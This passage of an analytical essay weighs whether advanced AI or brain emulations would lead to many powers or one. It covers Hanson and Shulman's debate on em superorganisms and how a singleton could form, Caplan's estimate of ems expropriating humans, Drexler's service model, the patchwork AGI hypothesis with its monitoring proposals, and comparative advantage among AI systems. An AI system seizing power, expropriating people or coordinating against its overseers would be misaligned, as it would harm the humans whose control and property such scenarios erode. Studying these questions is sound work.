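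Hanson's forecast is still far from a world with one owner. Clans would trade, share legal liability and bargain over wages as units, but an em would normally work in a team with members of other clans, since a good team needs different kinds of knowledge and ways of thinking. Shifting coalitions of clans might dominate the politics of firms and cities. In the talk, Hanson projects that the richest individual would own about 3% of the world's wealth, compared with 0.02% in 2012. He extends existing patterns of inequality to people who don't die and so don't leave their fortunes to less gifted children. This is a reasonable way to estimate how rich the luckiest investor might become, but it can't show whether somebody would seize the rest by force.

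Distance would also divide the ems into separate cities, but it is a poor reason to expect separate powers. Hanson expects ems to crowd into a few dense cities because two ems running at 1,000 times human speed can meet in virtual reality without noticeable delay only if their hardware is within about 15 kilometres. Yet a signal would reach the far side of the Earth in about a minute of such an em's own time, and human empires have governed provinces that were months away by ship.

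### How far ahead the first project would be

Hanson considered the transition in *Emulations Go Foom* (2008), a post from his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He expects most emulation projects to run out of money within a decade, until one produces an em that is clearly sane and cooperative. The news would attract enormous investment. He can't imagine many ways to emulate a brain, so rivals could follow the same route, and he doubts the leader would be much more than a year ahead.

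The leader would then try to make its ems cheaper and begin selling them once they cost less than human workers in some profession. The revenue might help it pull ahead, though the first project to emulate a brain might not be the first to sell ems or to make them very cheap. Hanson grants that the leader's shareholders could gain trillions of dollars. A leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution began there. He thinks anything beyond that would require a strong world government or a powerful cartel.

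A year's lead would be enormous at the growth rates he expects later. But in his account, fast growth starts only when ems are on sale and other groups have them too, so the size of the lead depends on whether the leader sells its ems.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who wrote long replies to the post, thought that a leader would have strong reasons to keep its ems for itself. While the design stayed secret, it could rent computers, fill them with em researchers, and get far more research for its money than rivals who had to hire people. Hanson answered that every em kept for research costs the firm the revenue it could have earned by renting that em out. This is correct as accounting, but a leader that gives up all that revenue still gets a research staff that nobody else can hire.

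Another participant, James Miller, pointed out that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever money it needed. Shulman doubted that a firm would be making these decisions, because he expected any American or Chinese president who understood the technology to nationalise it.

### Shulman's superorganisms

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman developed his replies into a general argument. He defines a superorganism as a group of related ems who are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

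Shulman's first premise is that ems' readiness to be deleted makes a superorganism more productive. Human performance varies with tiredness, boredom and distraction. A superorganism could save an em at its best moment, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the best performers as the starting point for the next round, and delete the others. An em who cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape such treatment.

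He also argues that the group could ensure its members' loyalty by putting copies through psychological tests and staged temptations, and by examining their software directly. Experience might still change a copy's values, so each copy would agree to be deleted after a limited time, and a fresh copy from the same saved state would replace it.

A project would also need people whose copies would accept being deleted, but only a few, since it can copy them without limit. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone with this view may see deletion as little worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept it as a soldier accepts the risk of death.

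Competition favors superorganisms. When wages barely cover hardware, even a small advantage lets one group outbid the others, as in the accounting example. A country that banned superorganisms might fall behind one that allowed them. Superorganisms would also have an advantage in war. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other by striking first but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. Individuals who value their own lives would dread this, but a superorganism would treat the losses as ordinary deletion and rebuild on captured resources.

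Several superorganisms might survive, so none of this yet produces a single power. Shulman's last step is an agreement between them. Each would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, which could watch everyone for violations. The inspectors could send only short public messages and regularly return to a saved state so that they carried no secrets home. The superorganisms would have a reason to agree because unrestrained competition could force all of them to make risky changes to their own minds. Such a coalition could grow into a singleton by adding members.

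The war example is less persuasive in a world that is already multipolar. At one doubling a month, a power that lost 90% of its population could recover in a little over three months. But if there were ten equal powers, the attacker would begin that recovery at a tenth of its former strength, facing eight rivals that had lost nothing, and its members' willingness to die would not protect it from them. Shulman's inspection teams are a more plausible route to unity because they give every party a reason to join.

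### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson accepts that shared values help a group to coordinate but doubts that the benefits keep growing with the group's size. Loyalty is strong within an animal's body or a small team and weaker in a species or a nation, even though evolution and competition have had plenty of time to extend it. The parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, and their values may drift apart as they do. Finding and correcting every divergence could take a lot of effort. A group can also coordinate badly even when all its members want the same thing.

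His most specific objection is that if a superorganism keeps returning to one saved mind, it loses what the copies learned in different jobs, because nobody can merge the copies. The version that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Selecting hard for loyalty might also weaken other traits, such as mental agility.

Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the gains Shulman describes, and more cheaply. An em could agree before copying that each copy will start with certain resources and will end when it can no longer support itself. Ems need property rights anyway to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rules within a clan adds little cost. He concludes that em organisations might at most be somewhat larger than ours.

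Hanson and Shulman agree more on the first premise than their exchange suggests. In *The Age of Em*, most of the work falls to "spurs", copies that an em makes at the start of a working day and that end or retire when it is over. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. He and Shulman mainly disagree about whether this kind of loyalty could hold together an army or a state.

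Hanson's objection about learning is strong for engineers and managers, whose work changes constantly. It is weaker for guards, soldiers and inspectors, the workers a would-be world government needs most, because they could do much of their work from the same saved state for months. His evidence from biology and business is also less relevant because no animal group or company has been able to restore its members from a backup. Shulman, however, does not show that a superorganism with excellent guards would win the economic competition it needs to win to pay for them.

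### Caplan's objections

In another objection to the scenario, Bryan Caplan asks on Econlib why employers would copy ambitious people with full private lives when they could copy humble workaholics who serve without complaint. If employers copied the workaholics, he argues, humans would stay in charge, and ems would dominate them no more than ordinary employees dominate shareholders. The powers in such a world would be the human owners, however many clans worked for them. Hanson replied in the comments that control isn't always easy, and pointed to how little control shareholders have over public companies.

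Caplan's objection supports Shulman in one respect, because if employers can reliably select for obedience, a state or a company can also staff itself with loyal copies. But the objection doesn't establish how many states and companies would do so.

If ems instead keep ordinary human ambitions, Caplan expects them to turn on their human owners. He imagines a 0.5% chance that any one generation of ems expropriates humanity. Because ems live through millennia, or roughly a hundred generations, in a human year, he puts the yearly chance at about 40%. The 0.5% is invented, and the calculation treats each generation's risk as independent. But Hanson expects peace because taking human property would threaten the legal and financial system that protects the ems' own property, and that reason would apply equally to every generation.

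Caplan also rejects the growth rates. He argues that zoning laws, scarce resources, politics, and any task that ems do badly could each hold the economy back. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate, and in a shorter post on Econlib he says that the world economy will never double in a year. He does not estimate how much each obstacle would matter. If he is right, a multipolar outcome becomes easier to maintain, because a head start is worth much less when growth is slow.

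### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a web summary by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, no one has yet recorded the individual activity of nearly all the neurons in any animal. The best recordings cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of the 300 neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. Complete wiring diagrams exist for the worm and the adult fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail is one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole.

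Working models are even more limited. *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by Schons, describes a Berkeley model that used the wiring of all 140,000 neurons in a fly's brain and reproduced feeding and grooming. Its makers had to silence most of the virtual brain, and the model could neither fly nor learn. A team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120th of normal speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. Because the team had guessed the connections from a coarse MRI scan, the simulation showed that computers can handle a network of roughly that size, but it showed very little about emulating a person.

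The main shortage is biological data, which is becoming cheaper to collect. Mapping each neuron in the first worm wiring diagram cost about $16,500, while the cost has been about $100 per neuron in recent projects on small animals. Schons estimates that the first human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars if emulations of small animals succeed first. He adds that it could easily cost ten times as much and take 20 to 50 years longer.

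Even the first human emulation would not start Hanson's economy. Schons expects it to be generic, built from data on many brains and without any particular person's memories or personality, whereas Hanson's clans are copies of unusually productive individuals. An emulation would also need the ability to learn in order to hold a job, and most current models leave out the lasting changes in connections between neurons that learning depends on.

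Running costs would be another obstacle at first. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum post, estimates that one human-speed em would need 10,000 to 40,000 high-end GPUs, though its author made many of the post's estimates with an AI model's help. With 20,000 GPUs rented at an assumed $2 an hour each, an em would cost $40,000 an hour. To compete with a person who earns $50 an hour, it would have to become 800 times cheaper. Hanson expected several orders of magnitude of easy savings after the first success, so the initial cost is a reason to expect a delay but does not refute him.

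Timing is a more serious problem. Hanson assumed in his book that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. The forum post's author expects general AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, which would be before Schons's date. Trained models already do paid work in software and many other fields, while brain emulation has a few hundred dedicated researchers.

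### If the workers are trained models

Much of Hanson's economic analysis doesn't depend on the workers being copies of human brains. In the 2012 talk, he separates the conclusions that hold for any easily copied robot that can do most jobs from those that hold only for ems. The first group includes an explosion in the number of workers, wages that fall to the cost of the machines, very fast growth, and humans who live on property because they can't live on wages. If trained models could replace people in nearly all work, only the hardware figure in the accounting example would need to change.

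The thousand clans belong to the second group. Millions of capable and different people already exist, and an em project could scan as many as it could pay for. But every trained model has to come from a developer, and few organisations can afford to train the best ones. A handful of model families might then take the place of a thousand clans. Hanson says that robots in general would usually come from a limited number of sources for any one type of task.

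An em remembers being a person and wants things for itself, so a clan of copies could plausibly save, invest and defend its interests. A trained model's earnings instead go to whoever owns or rents it. Unless models come to pursue their own aims, the independent powers in an economy of trained models are companies, states and their customers.

Hanson's answers to Shulman are also somewhat weaker when applied to AI models. In the 2008 debate he doubted that copies would stay loyal, because twins fight and ideologues split into factions. Developers can train a model's dispositions directly, though not yet reliably. They can also train its successor on records of what thousands of copies did in different jobs, which avoids much of the waste he expected from returning to a single saved mind. Shulman (2010), in *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*,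 had already applied the superorganism argument to any intelligent software that is easy to copy.

The reply about property rights holds up best, because contracts between owners can work whether the workers are copied human minds or AI models. But someone must be able to enforce those contracts against the largest owner, and an economy with a handful of model families would have fewer parties strong enough to do that than one with a thousand clans.

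## General intelligence as a network of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that AI systems could together do everything people might want from a superintelligence, even if no single system could do it all. His argument doesn't require systems as general as Hanson's ems, each of which is a whole mind that could learn almost any job its human original could. Drexler wrote the text between 2016 and 2018, before large language models, so he was mostly picturing separate programs for separate jobs.

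### AI as the output of research

Drexler starts from how people make AI. Developers design, train, test and release a system, which then performs a task, or what he calls a service, for a client. The client can be a person or another program. For example, the route planner in a self-driving car relies on a component that recognises pedestrians. His model, comprehensive AI services (CAIS), describes where this process leads as services come to cover nearly every task. He uses "comprehensive" to mean what "general" means in artificial general intelligence.

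Drexler's services perform bounded tasks, which have a limited scope and a definite end. His main example is translation. A translator that knew more chemistry, history and psychology would translate better, so a superhuman one might know an enormous amount about the world, but its job would still end when it finished the text. Nick Bostrom had argued that AIs with very different goals would all have reasons to protect themselves and acquire resources. Drexler answers that this holds only for goals of indefinite scope and duration, since resources acquired next year can't help translate a page now. He also expects competition to keep services narrow, because every ability a task doesn't need uses computing power.

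The collection as a whole is general because it includes a service that develops new services. Suppose a hospital wants a system to schedule its operating theatres and nobody sells one. One service collects the staff's requirements, another generates designs, a third trains the candidate systems and a fourth tests them for faults. After release, another service monitors the results and suggests upgrades. No single service has to be good at everything, but a pool of services that could build any new service on request would have what Drexler regards as the essence of general intelligence, an open-ended ability to acquire new abilities.

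In CAIS, a client could also order an agent, a system that plans and acts in the world to reach a goal, as one product among others. Developers can fix an agent's abilities before release and do the learning elsewhere. For example, a thousand self-driving cars gather driving experience a thousand times as fast as one car. If the developer used that experience to retrain the software centrally and sent the new version to every car, they would all improve much faster than a car that learned only from its own journeys.

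This arithmetic favours whoever has the largest fleet, so it fits poorly with a world of many equal powers. Drexler holds that automated research is compatible with both strong and weak centralisation. CAIS is a forecast of how AI systems will divide their work, and it leaves open how many people or companies will own them.

### Improvement without a self-improving agent

In Yudkowsky's account of takeoff, an AI improves its own design and then uses the better design to improve itself again. Drexler accepts that AI can speed up AI research without any obvious limit, but he thinks this doesn't require a single system that improves itself. If AI can eventually automate every human task, it can automate every task people do in AI research, such as designing chips, searching for better network architectures, inventing training methods and writing tests. Different systems can do different tasks.

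Suppose a chip-design service produces a chip that is twice as fast. An architecture-search service runs on the new chips, tests twice as many designs, and finds a neural network that learns from less data. Developers use that network to train the next chip-design service, which designs an even better chip. The gains compound even though each step is a bounded task and no program has altered itself.

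When Drexler published, researchers had already used machine learning to find better network architectures and learning algorithms, though people still had to define the range of options to search. He argues that the distributed loop will come before an AI that can rewrite itself into a superintelligence, because such an AI would have to be good at AI development before it was good at taking over the world. Its developers would already have used AI with weaker versions of that skill in their normal research. By the time anyone could build the dangerous agent, the world would have powerful services to help contain it.

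That order of events is plausible, but the containment also requires enough time between the two stages and more than one developer with the services. A company could sell translation to everybody while keeping its chip-design and architecture-search services for itself, much as Shulman expected a leading em project to keep its researchers. One power would then control the improvement, even though it was spread across many systems.

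### Would people settle for services?

People often want somebody to act for them. A customer who wants a company audited, for example, does not want to manage forty separate programs. Drexler replies that coordination is a service too. A fully developed CAIS would include a service that presents all the others through a single interface, and the customer would see something much like an obedient general AI.

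He also distinguishes tactical decisions from strategic ones. On battlefields and in markets, faster reactions can win, so competition pushes people to hand over tactical control. Strategic decisions carry higher stakes and usually leave people time to compare several pieces of advice, so people face less pressure to hand them over.

Both replies are weaker than they first appear. A coordinating service that takes an open-ended request, makes a plan, and directs other services for weeks is hard to distinguish from an agent. CAIS still lets people inspect and replace the parts, which matters for safety, but a hurried customer might not pay for that. On strategy, an adviser whose recommendations nearly always turn out well may end up making the decisions, even if a person signs off on them.

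Drexler says people will want AI agents that plan and act in the world, and that somebody will probably build the self-modifying kind unless others actively prevent it. He claims such agents would add little practical value to what services already offer. After language models arrived, he added that it looked as if general agents could be reached more directly than he had once thought. Tomašev and colleagues describe a market that already ranges from highly specific automated workflows to general-purpose personal assistants.

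### One model for many services

Experience with deep learning raises a harder problem for CAIS. Rohin Shah argues that one system trained on a whole task tends to beat one that people have assembled from parts, and his objection applies to Drexler's services at least as much as to Hanson's modules.

Drexler accepted that end-to-end training, in which a single system learns the whole task from raw input to final result, works well when there is one task and one measure of success. He doubted that a system could learn both witty conversation and skilful driving from any single measure, since researchers were struggling to transfer skills even between similar video games. He also thought separately trained parts would be more reliable. For example, a self-driving car would do better with a model of children's behaviour that had learned from more than traffic, because children often chase balls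 on playgrounds but rarely into roads.

A language model trained on a single objective, predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text, learns something about nearly every subject people write about, and developers can then adapt it to particular jobs. Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, and had argued that a unified general system would be more complicated to build than a set of services. One model could now provide many of these services, and he later accepted that language models had undercut his argument significantly, though not decisively.

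He still thought the services model described AI well, because a general model is easy to specialise. A developer can give it instructions, or train it a little further, to get a focused product at low cost. AI services can therefore still have bounded roles, but they may not be separately built systems, since forty services may now be one model with forty sets of instructions.

### The patchwork hypothesis

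Tomašev and colleagues cite CAIS as a forerunner of their hypothesis. They begin by noting that AI abilities are uneven, so a model may answer questions at the level of a doctoral student and then fail at something trivial. Agents also differ in their tools and in their scaffolding, the surrounding program that controls when a model searches, runs code or checks its work. Scaffolding designed for one field can make an agent worse in others, so developers may create specialists without intending to. If specialists with different strengths pass work to one another, the group might have general intelligence even if no single member does.

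Their example is a financial report that is too much for any one agent.

1. Agent A, the orchestrator, divides up the job and asks Agent B to find market news and company filings.
2. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
3. Agent D, which can run code, analyses the trends in those figures.
4. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

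The example is easy to follow but not very strong, because what the agents lack is mostly access to tools. Given a search engine, a document reader and permission to run code, Agent A might write the report alone. The hypothesis is more convincing where one agent cannot simply be given what another has. Tomašev and colleagues mention two such limits, specialised training data and the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once).

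An orchestrator needs information about which agents exist, what they are good at and how to split a job among them. A network could therefore become general quite suddenly if somebody introduced a better orchestrator, even if every other agent stayed the same. General ability might also emerge without an orchestrator, if agents could find each other in public directories or buy each other's skills.

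For this to happen at scale, agents from different developers need a common way to communicate. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, and nobody will build a separate connection for each one. With a shared protocol, each agent needs only one adapter. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects AI systems to data and tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol lets agents deal with one another. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the spread of such standards may contribute as much to general ability as improvements in the agents themselves. The network will remain sparse if connecting an agent stays difficult, but if it becomes almost effortless, the network could become dense faster than anybody can build safeguards for it.

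The network might also include people. Tomašev and colleagues still count it as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if agents set the objectives and hire humans only for narrow expert jobs or physical work.

### Recognising general ability in a network

A network that nobody designed has no release date, so developers can't test it before release as they can a single system. Tomašev and colleagues propose that a patchwork AGI exists when a network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, and does so across enough kinds of thinking to count as general.

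The paper proposes that overseers track the most complex tasks that the best groups of agents complete, how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability, and whether the network is consolidating. A sudden jump in problem-solving would be especially worrying if the same agents were also accumulating resources and coordinating more closely. Since general ability may build up gradually, the paper recommends watching trends as well as setting thresholds.

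These conditions would be hard to apply. The paper does not specify how many kinds of thinking are enough. To show that no member could have solved a task alone, researchers would have to test every member with as much time and computing power as the group had. Otherwise, the group might succeed only because it had more of either. Agents are also easy to copy, delete and restart, so it may be unclear which agents are members.

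If one member of the network became general by itself, the network would be more capable than ever but would no longer meet the first condition, because that member could do the tasks alone. The conditions can identify a patchwork AGI, but a regulator who relied on them to detect AGI of any kind would miss a single general system.

### Do groups beat single models?

The patchwork hypothesis needs groups of AI systems to do things that single systems can't. Experiments give it partial support.

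Much of the apparent advantage of groups of agents comes from extra computing. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares single agents with groups on questions that require combining several facts, giving each side the same budget of reasoning text. Single agents matched or beat the groups. The paper explains this with the data processing inequality from information theory. If one agent reads a set of documents and sends a summary to another, the summary can lose information about the answer but can't add any. So a single agent that made perfect use of everything it read would never gain from passing its work to another.

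Real models use what they read imperfectly, and the same argument implies that groups become competitive when a single agent gets worse at using its context. In *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026), a small Llama model working alone solved 80% of two-step reasoning problems and none of the four-step ones, while multi-agent arrangements stayed between 60% and 100%. But models that were stronger to begin with gained more from working in groups, and the paper concludes that coordination amplifies reasoning ability without creating it. The gain on four-step problems was large, so a group can do a job its members can't do alone when the job breaks into steps that each can manage, but it can't supply a kind of reasoning that all of them lack.

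Different models might make up for each other's weaknesses. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, had four leading models from different companies propose answers and vote until they agreed. The group did at least as well as its best member on tests of science, instruction-following and reasoning. This is encouraging for the hypothesis, though all four models were generalists answering the same question, whereas the agents in the financial example divide the labour.

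*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to that example, with one orchestrator directing a few specialised assistants. On tasks that relied heavily on tools, teams of small models could beat much larger single models, even when the large models had the same kind of direct access to tools. A team's success depended mainly on how capable its orchestrator was. Letting the orchestrator reason at length helped most, while letting the assistants do so helped little or made results worse.

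Specialised agents may remain useful as models improve. *PublicAgent* (2025), which describes a system for analysing public data, reports that specialised agents helped strong models as well as weak ones. With the strongest model tested, they won 97.5% of comparisons on average. The paper covers only one application, and its strongest model, an open one with 120 billion parameters, was well short of the best available.

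The finding about orchestrators poses the biggest problem for the patchwork picture. If most of a network's ability comes from one member, a general network may require an orchestrator that is already nearly general. The network would then resemble a capable manager with assistants more than a patchwork of equals, and whoever supplied the best orchestrator would have a strong position in it.

### When single agents can work for longer

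Tomašev and colleagues support their hypothesis partly by pointing out that agents can't complete long tasks. They say most models have a time horizon of less than three hours on software work. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes half the time.

The best models have since gone well past that. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), the evaluation organisation METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about two working days. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure is best read as a minimum.

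The statement about most models may still be true, since many models in use are small and cheap. But the hypothesis is about what becomes general first, which depends far more on the best single system than on the typical one. Short time horizons are therefore no longer a good reason to expect a network to become general before any single system does. The remaining arguments for the hypothesis are that AI abilities are uneven and that cheaper specialists will win customers. The unevenness is still a serious argument, because a model that completes half of a set of two-day software tasks may be poor at much of what people do.

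Progress that brings single agents closer to general ability also brings networks closer, because it makes each step more reliable. If a job passes through ten agents and each does its part correctly 90% of the time, the whole job succeeds only about 35% of the time, but at 99% each it succeeds about 90% of the time. METR's figure therefore can't show whether networks or single agents will become general first. It does suggest that any period in which only networks are general will be shorter than it seemed when the best agents could manage only a few hours' work.

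The distinction between a single agent and a group is becoming blurred because, as Tomašev and colleagues note, some products that look like one agent are already orchestrated groups of agents. If general ability first appears in such a product, the hypothesis will be literally correct, since the ability will belong to a group. But one company will have built the group and will control it, which is the situation the paper contrasts with a patchwork.

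### From general ability to superintelligence

Networks could matter even if a single system becomes general first. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper, describes four possible pathways from human-level AI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which it characterises as a system more capable than large organisations of people. One pathway is to form large collectives of AI agents. The others are making general AI systems larger, finding a new kind of AI, and using AI to improve AI. Several of these pathways could operate at once.

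Longer time horizons do not weaken this version, because it assumes that the members of the collective are already generally capable. It does require a great many of them, and Genewein and colleagues estimate how fast the computing power to run them might grow. They estimate that each year hardware gets 1.5 times better for the same money, spending on it grows by a factor of 2.5, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these multiply effective computing power by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply the number of AI instances that can run by 10 billion, a number larger than the present human population.

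They expect the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work to fall at least fourfold each year, even if spending stopped growing. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years and a little under $1,000 in ten. They expect the mental work that today's AI can do to become a commodity sold by interchangeable suppliers, which would favour a world of many powers. They make an exception for contests such as cyber-defence, where somebody with last year's model may lose to somebody with this year's. One power would also be most likely to defeat the others in contests of that kind.

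These estimates show how many agents there might be but not how well they would work together. A billion copies that all make the same mistake would not do much better than one. The trends would also help the other three pathways, so they give little reason to expect a collective to reach superintelligence before a larger single system does.

### A network that behaves as one agent

Drexler thinks the case for treating closely cooperating services as a single agent is extraordinarily weak. There is no standard way to combine the goals of several agents into one goal, and rational agents often fail to cooperate even when all of them would benefit. A client can consult one service without its rival, or have one look for faults in another's work, which would make no sense if they were a single entity. Some services are also fixed functions that turn an input into an output, so they can't negotiate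 with other services or adjust their behaviour to suit the others' plans.

This shows that a network need not be an agent, but Drexler acknowledges that a particular network might still behave like one. He compares a mature system of services to the world economy, which tends to acquire resources and improve its technology even though nobody directs it to. Services that interact closely could develop agent-like behaviour that no designer intended, and he calls for more research on how to prevent this. He also expects people to give some systems open-ended goals on purpose, such as making as much money as possible.

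Language models weaken Drexler's reassurances. He later pointed out that a model with no goals of its own can readily act as an agent with goals if instructed to. Services built on such models are also much better at negotiating than the fixed functions he had in mind. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a collection of agents could become a group agent with aims that differ from those of any member, as people do when they form a corporation.

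Much therefore depends on how people build the network. Services will have more difficulty acting together if they run on different models, keep no memory of earlier interactions and are rewarded for exposing one another's errors. An owner who controlled all the services could reverse each of these choices to save money or time.

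## Specialization, comparative advantage and trade among AI systems

Drexler's services and the patchwork hypothesis both need specialized AI systems that remain separate, and there is an economic reason to expect them. Tasks differ, so a system that is ideal for one will seldom be ideal for another. A specialist can do its own task more cheaply because it ignores everything else. Trade lets people combine the work of several specialists, so nobody has to build one system that does everything. Many distinct AI systems should therefore persist, even if one of them is more capable than all the others.

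The last step of the argument, that gains from trade will let the weaker trader survive, is doubtful. A small example shows when it holds.

### Why a weaker system might still have work

Suppose system A can make ten mathematical proofs or ten chip designs in an hour, while system B can make one proof or four designs. A is better at both. At first each system divides its time between the two tasks. Then A moves one hour from designs to proofs, and B moves five hours from proofs to designs.

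| Change | Proofs | Designs |
|---|---|---|
| A moves one hour to proofs | +10 | −10 |
| B moves five hours to designs | −5 | +20 |
| Both together | +5 | +10 |

The pair gains five proofs and ten designs without working any longer because the two systems give up different amounts to make the same good. In the time each takes to make one proof, A could make one design and B could make four. Each design therefore requires A to give up one proof, but B only a quarter of a proof. This gives B a comparative advantage in designs, which means that it gives up less of other goods to make them than its trading partner does.

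Any price between one and four designs per proof makes both systems better off. At a price of two, A could sell seven of its ten extra proofs for fourteen designs. A would then have three more proofs and four more designs than before, and B would have two more proofs and six more designs. B would still have a comparative advantage in designs even if A became a thousand times faster at both tasks.

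Economists developed the idea of comparative advantage to explain trade between countries. *The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity Optimises Productivity in Distributed Production Systems* (2026) reproduces it in a simulation of two countries with different strengths. When the countries can trade, each produces more of what it makes relatively efficiently, and together they consume more than they do without trade.

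### When the computers can run either system

A country's workers cannot quickly become as productive as those of a more productive country, but a computer that runs B can usually run something else. If B's computers can run copies of A at full speed, each hour on them produces ten designs instead of four, or ten proofs instead of one, so there is no reason to keep B. Trade theory shows how to make the best use of B's hours only if the computers have to keep running B.

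B's owner still has the computers, and might run A on them under licence. The owner would give up to six designs an hour for the licence, because A produces ten an hour and B only four. The option of going back to B therefore limits what A's owner can charge, even if nobody runs B any more. Many independent powers could also exist in a world where everyone uses the same system, as long as its maker could not take it away from them.

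Now suppose that A needs five times as much computing power as B. Per unit of computing power, A makes two proofs or two designs, while B makes one proof or four designs. It therefore makes sense to use B for designs and A for proofs. If A used 50 units of computing power on each task, it would produce 100 proofs and 100 designs. If B took over the designs with the same 50 units, there would be 200 designs and 100 proofs.

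Whether both systems stay in use depends on how much more computing A needs than B. If A needs less than 2.5 times as much, it is cheaper at both tasks and B goes unused. If A needs more than ten times as much, B is cheaper at both, and A stays in use only if its proofs are better. Between 2.5 and ten times, both stay in use.

Trade preserves a variety of AI systems only where the scarce resource can't move to the better system, or where a specialist system gets more done with each unit of it. Some resources are hard to move. A chip with one model's design etched into it can't run another model, and a law may forbid a hospital to send patient records elsewhere. The law is a weaker obstacle, since the hospital could install a copy of the better system in its own building.

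### The cost argument for specialists

Tomašev and colleagues base their economic argument mainly on cost. They consider the most advanced models far too expensive for most tasks because the extra quality is rarely worth the extra price. They note that businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough. Even if advanced models became much cheaper, custom specialist models might still cost slightly less.

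The position paper *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) gives much the same explanation as Drexler for the saving from specialization, which is that a specialist doesn't use capacity and computing on unrelated tasks. In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) add that the usual objections to specializing people are reasons to specialize machines. They argue that specialists should be built, which the market might or might not do.

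The possible savings are large. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for running language models, cites estimates by Belcak and colleagues that a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. Belcak and colleagues also estimate that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the requests that three open agent systems send to large ones. At a cost ratio above ten, B would take over even the proofs in the example if buyers found its proofs as good as A's, so the open question is usually the quality of the cheaper system's work.

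A cheap model need not be a specialist, though. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares the prices of twelve models on medical questions. Accuracy rises by 22 points as the price goes from $0.05 to $0.27 per thousand questions, but by only another 1.5 points over the next sevenfold increase. A thousand correct answers cost $3.29 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and $0.32 from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is one point less accurate. V4 Flash is a general model, and the only one of the smaller models to reach the level of human experts. Developers of general models can meet much of the demand for cheap AI by selling small versions, so that demand is a weaker reason to expect a world of specialists than it seems.

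Buyers might also pay the premium. One percentage point of accuracy means ten more correct answers per thousand questions. At those prices, each extra correct answer costs about 30 cents, which is very little for a medical question.

A specialized AI system can be much cheaper than a general one in percentage terms and still save its user very little money. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) puts the cost of its diagnostic system at $72 for 10,000 cases a year, compared with $128 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $110 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Switching would save a hospital at most $56 a year, which would not pay for an hour of an engineer's time. Genewein and colleagues cite two estimates of how fast the price of a fixed benchmark score has fallen since 2023, one of five to ten times a year and the other of thirteen. If specialized and general systems both became five times cheaper each year, the ratio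 of their costs would stay the same, but the $56 saving would shrink to about $2 after two years. Companies that make billions of requests would still care about the ratio, and they are the customers most likely to sustain demand for specialized systems.

Developers also have to find it worthwhile to specialize. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models two developers who compete on two skills that count equally. Developer *i* turns investments *x₁* and *x₂* into skill levels of *aᵢ* log(1 + *x₁*) and *bᵢ* log(1 + *x₂*), so each further unit of investment helps less than the last. Suppose the first developer puts its whole investment *s₁* into the first skill, and the second puts its whole investment *s₂* into the second. Neither will want to change course only if

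*a₁b₂* / (*a₂b₁*) ≥ (1 + *s₁*)(1 + *s₂*).

The left side measures how different the developers' strengths are. The right side grows with investment, because a developer who has used up the easy gains in one skill can still find them in the other. If each developer invests nine units, the left side must be at least 100, as it would be if each were ten times better at improving its own skill than the other skill.

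The same model predicts that developers with similar technology will converge on similar systems. The leading AI companies use similar methods, hardware and public text, so they are more likely to converge than to specialize. A smaller company with data that nobody else can get has a better reason to specialize, because its advantage could last.

### How specialists do against general models

Specialist models do best on narrow tasks with plenty of labelled examples. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) tested models on relation extraction, which means identifying how the people and things in a text are related, such as which university a person attended. They fine-tuned small models by training them further on examples of the task. Scores run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a model's answers that were right with the share of the real relations it found. On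 general texts, a fine-tuned model with half a billion parameters scored 0.83, GPT-5.4 scored 0.69 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.66.

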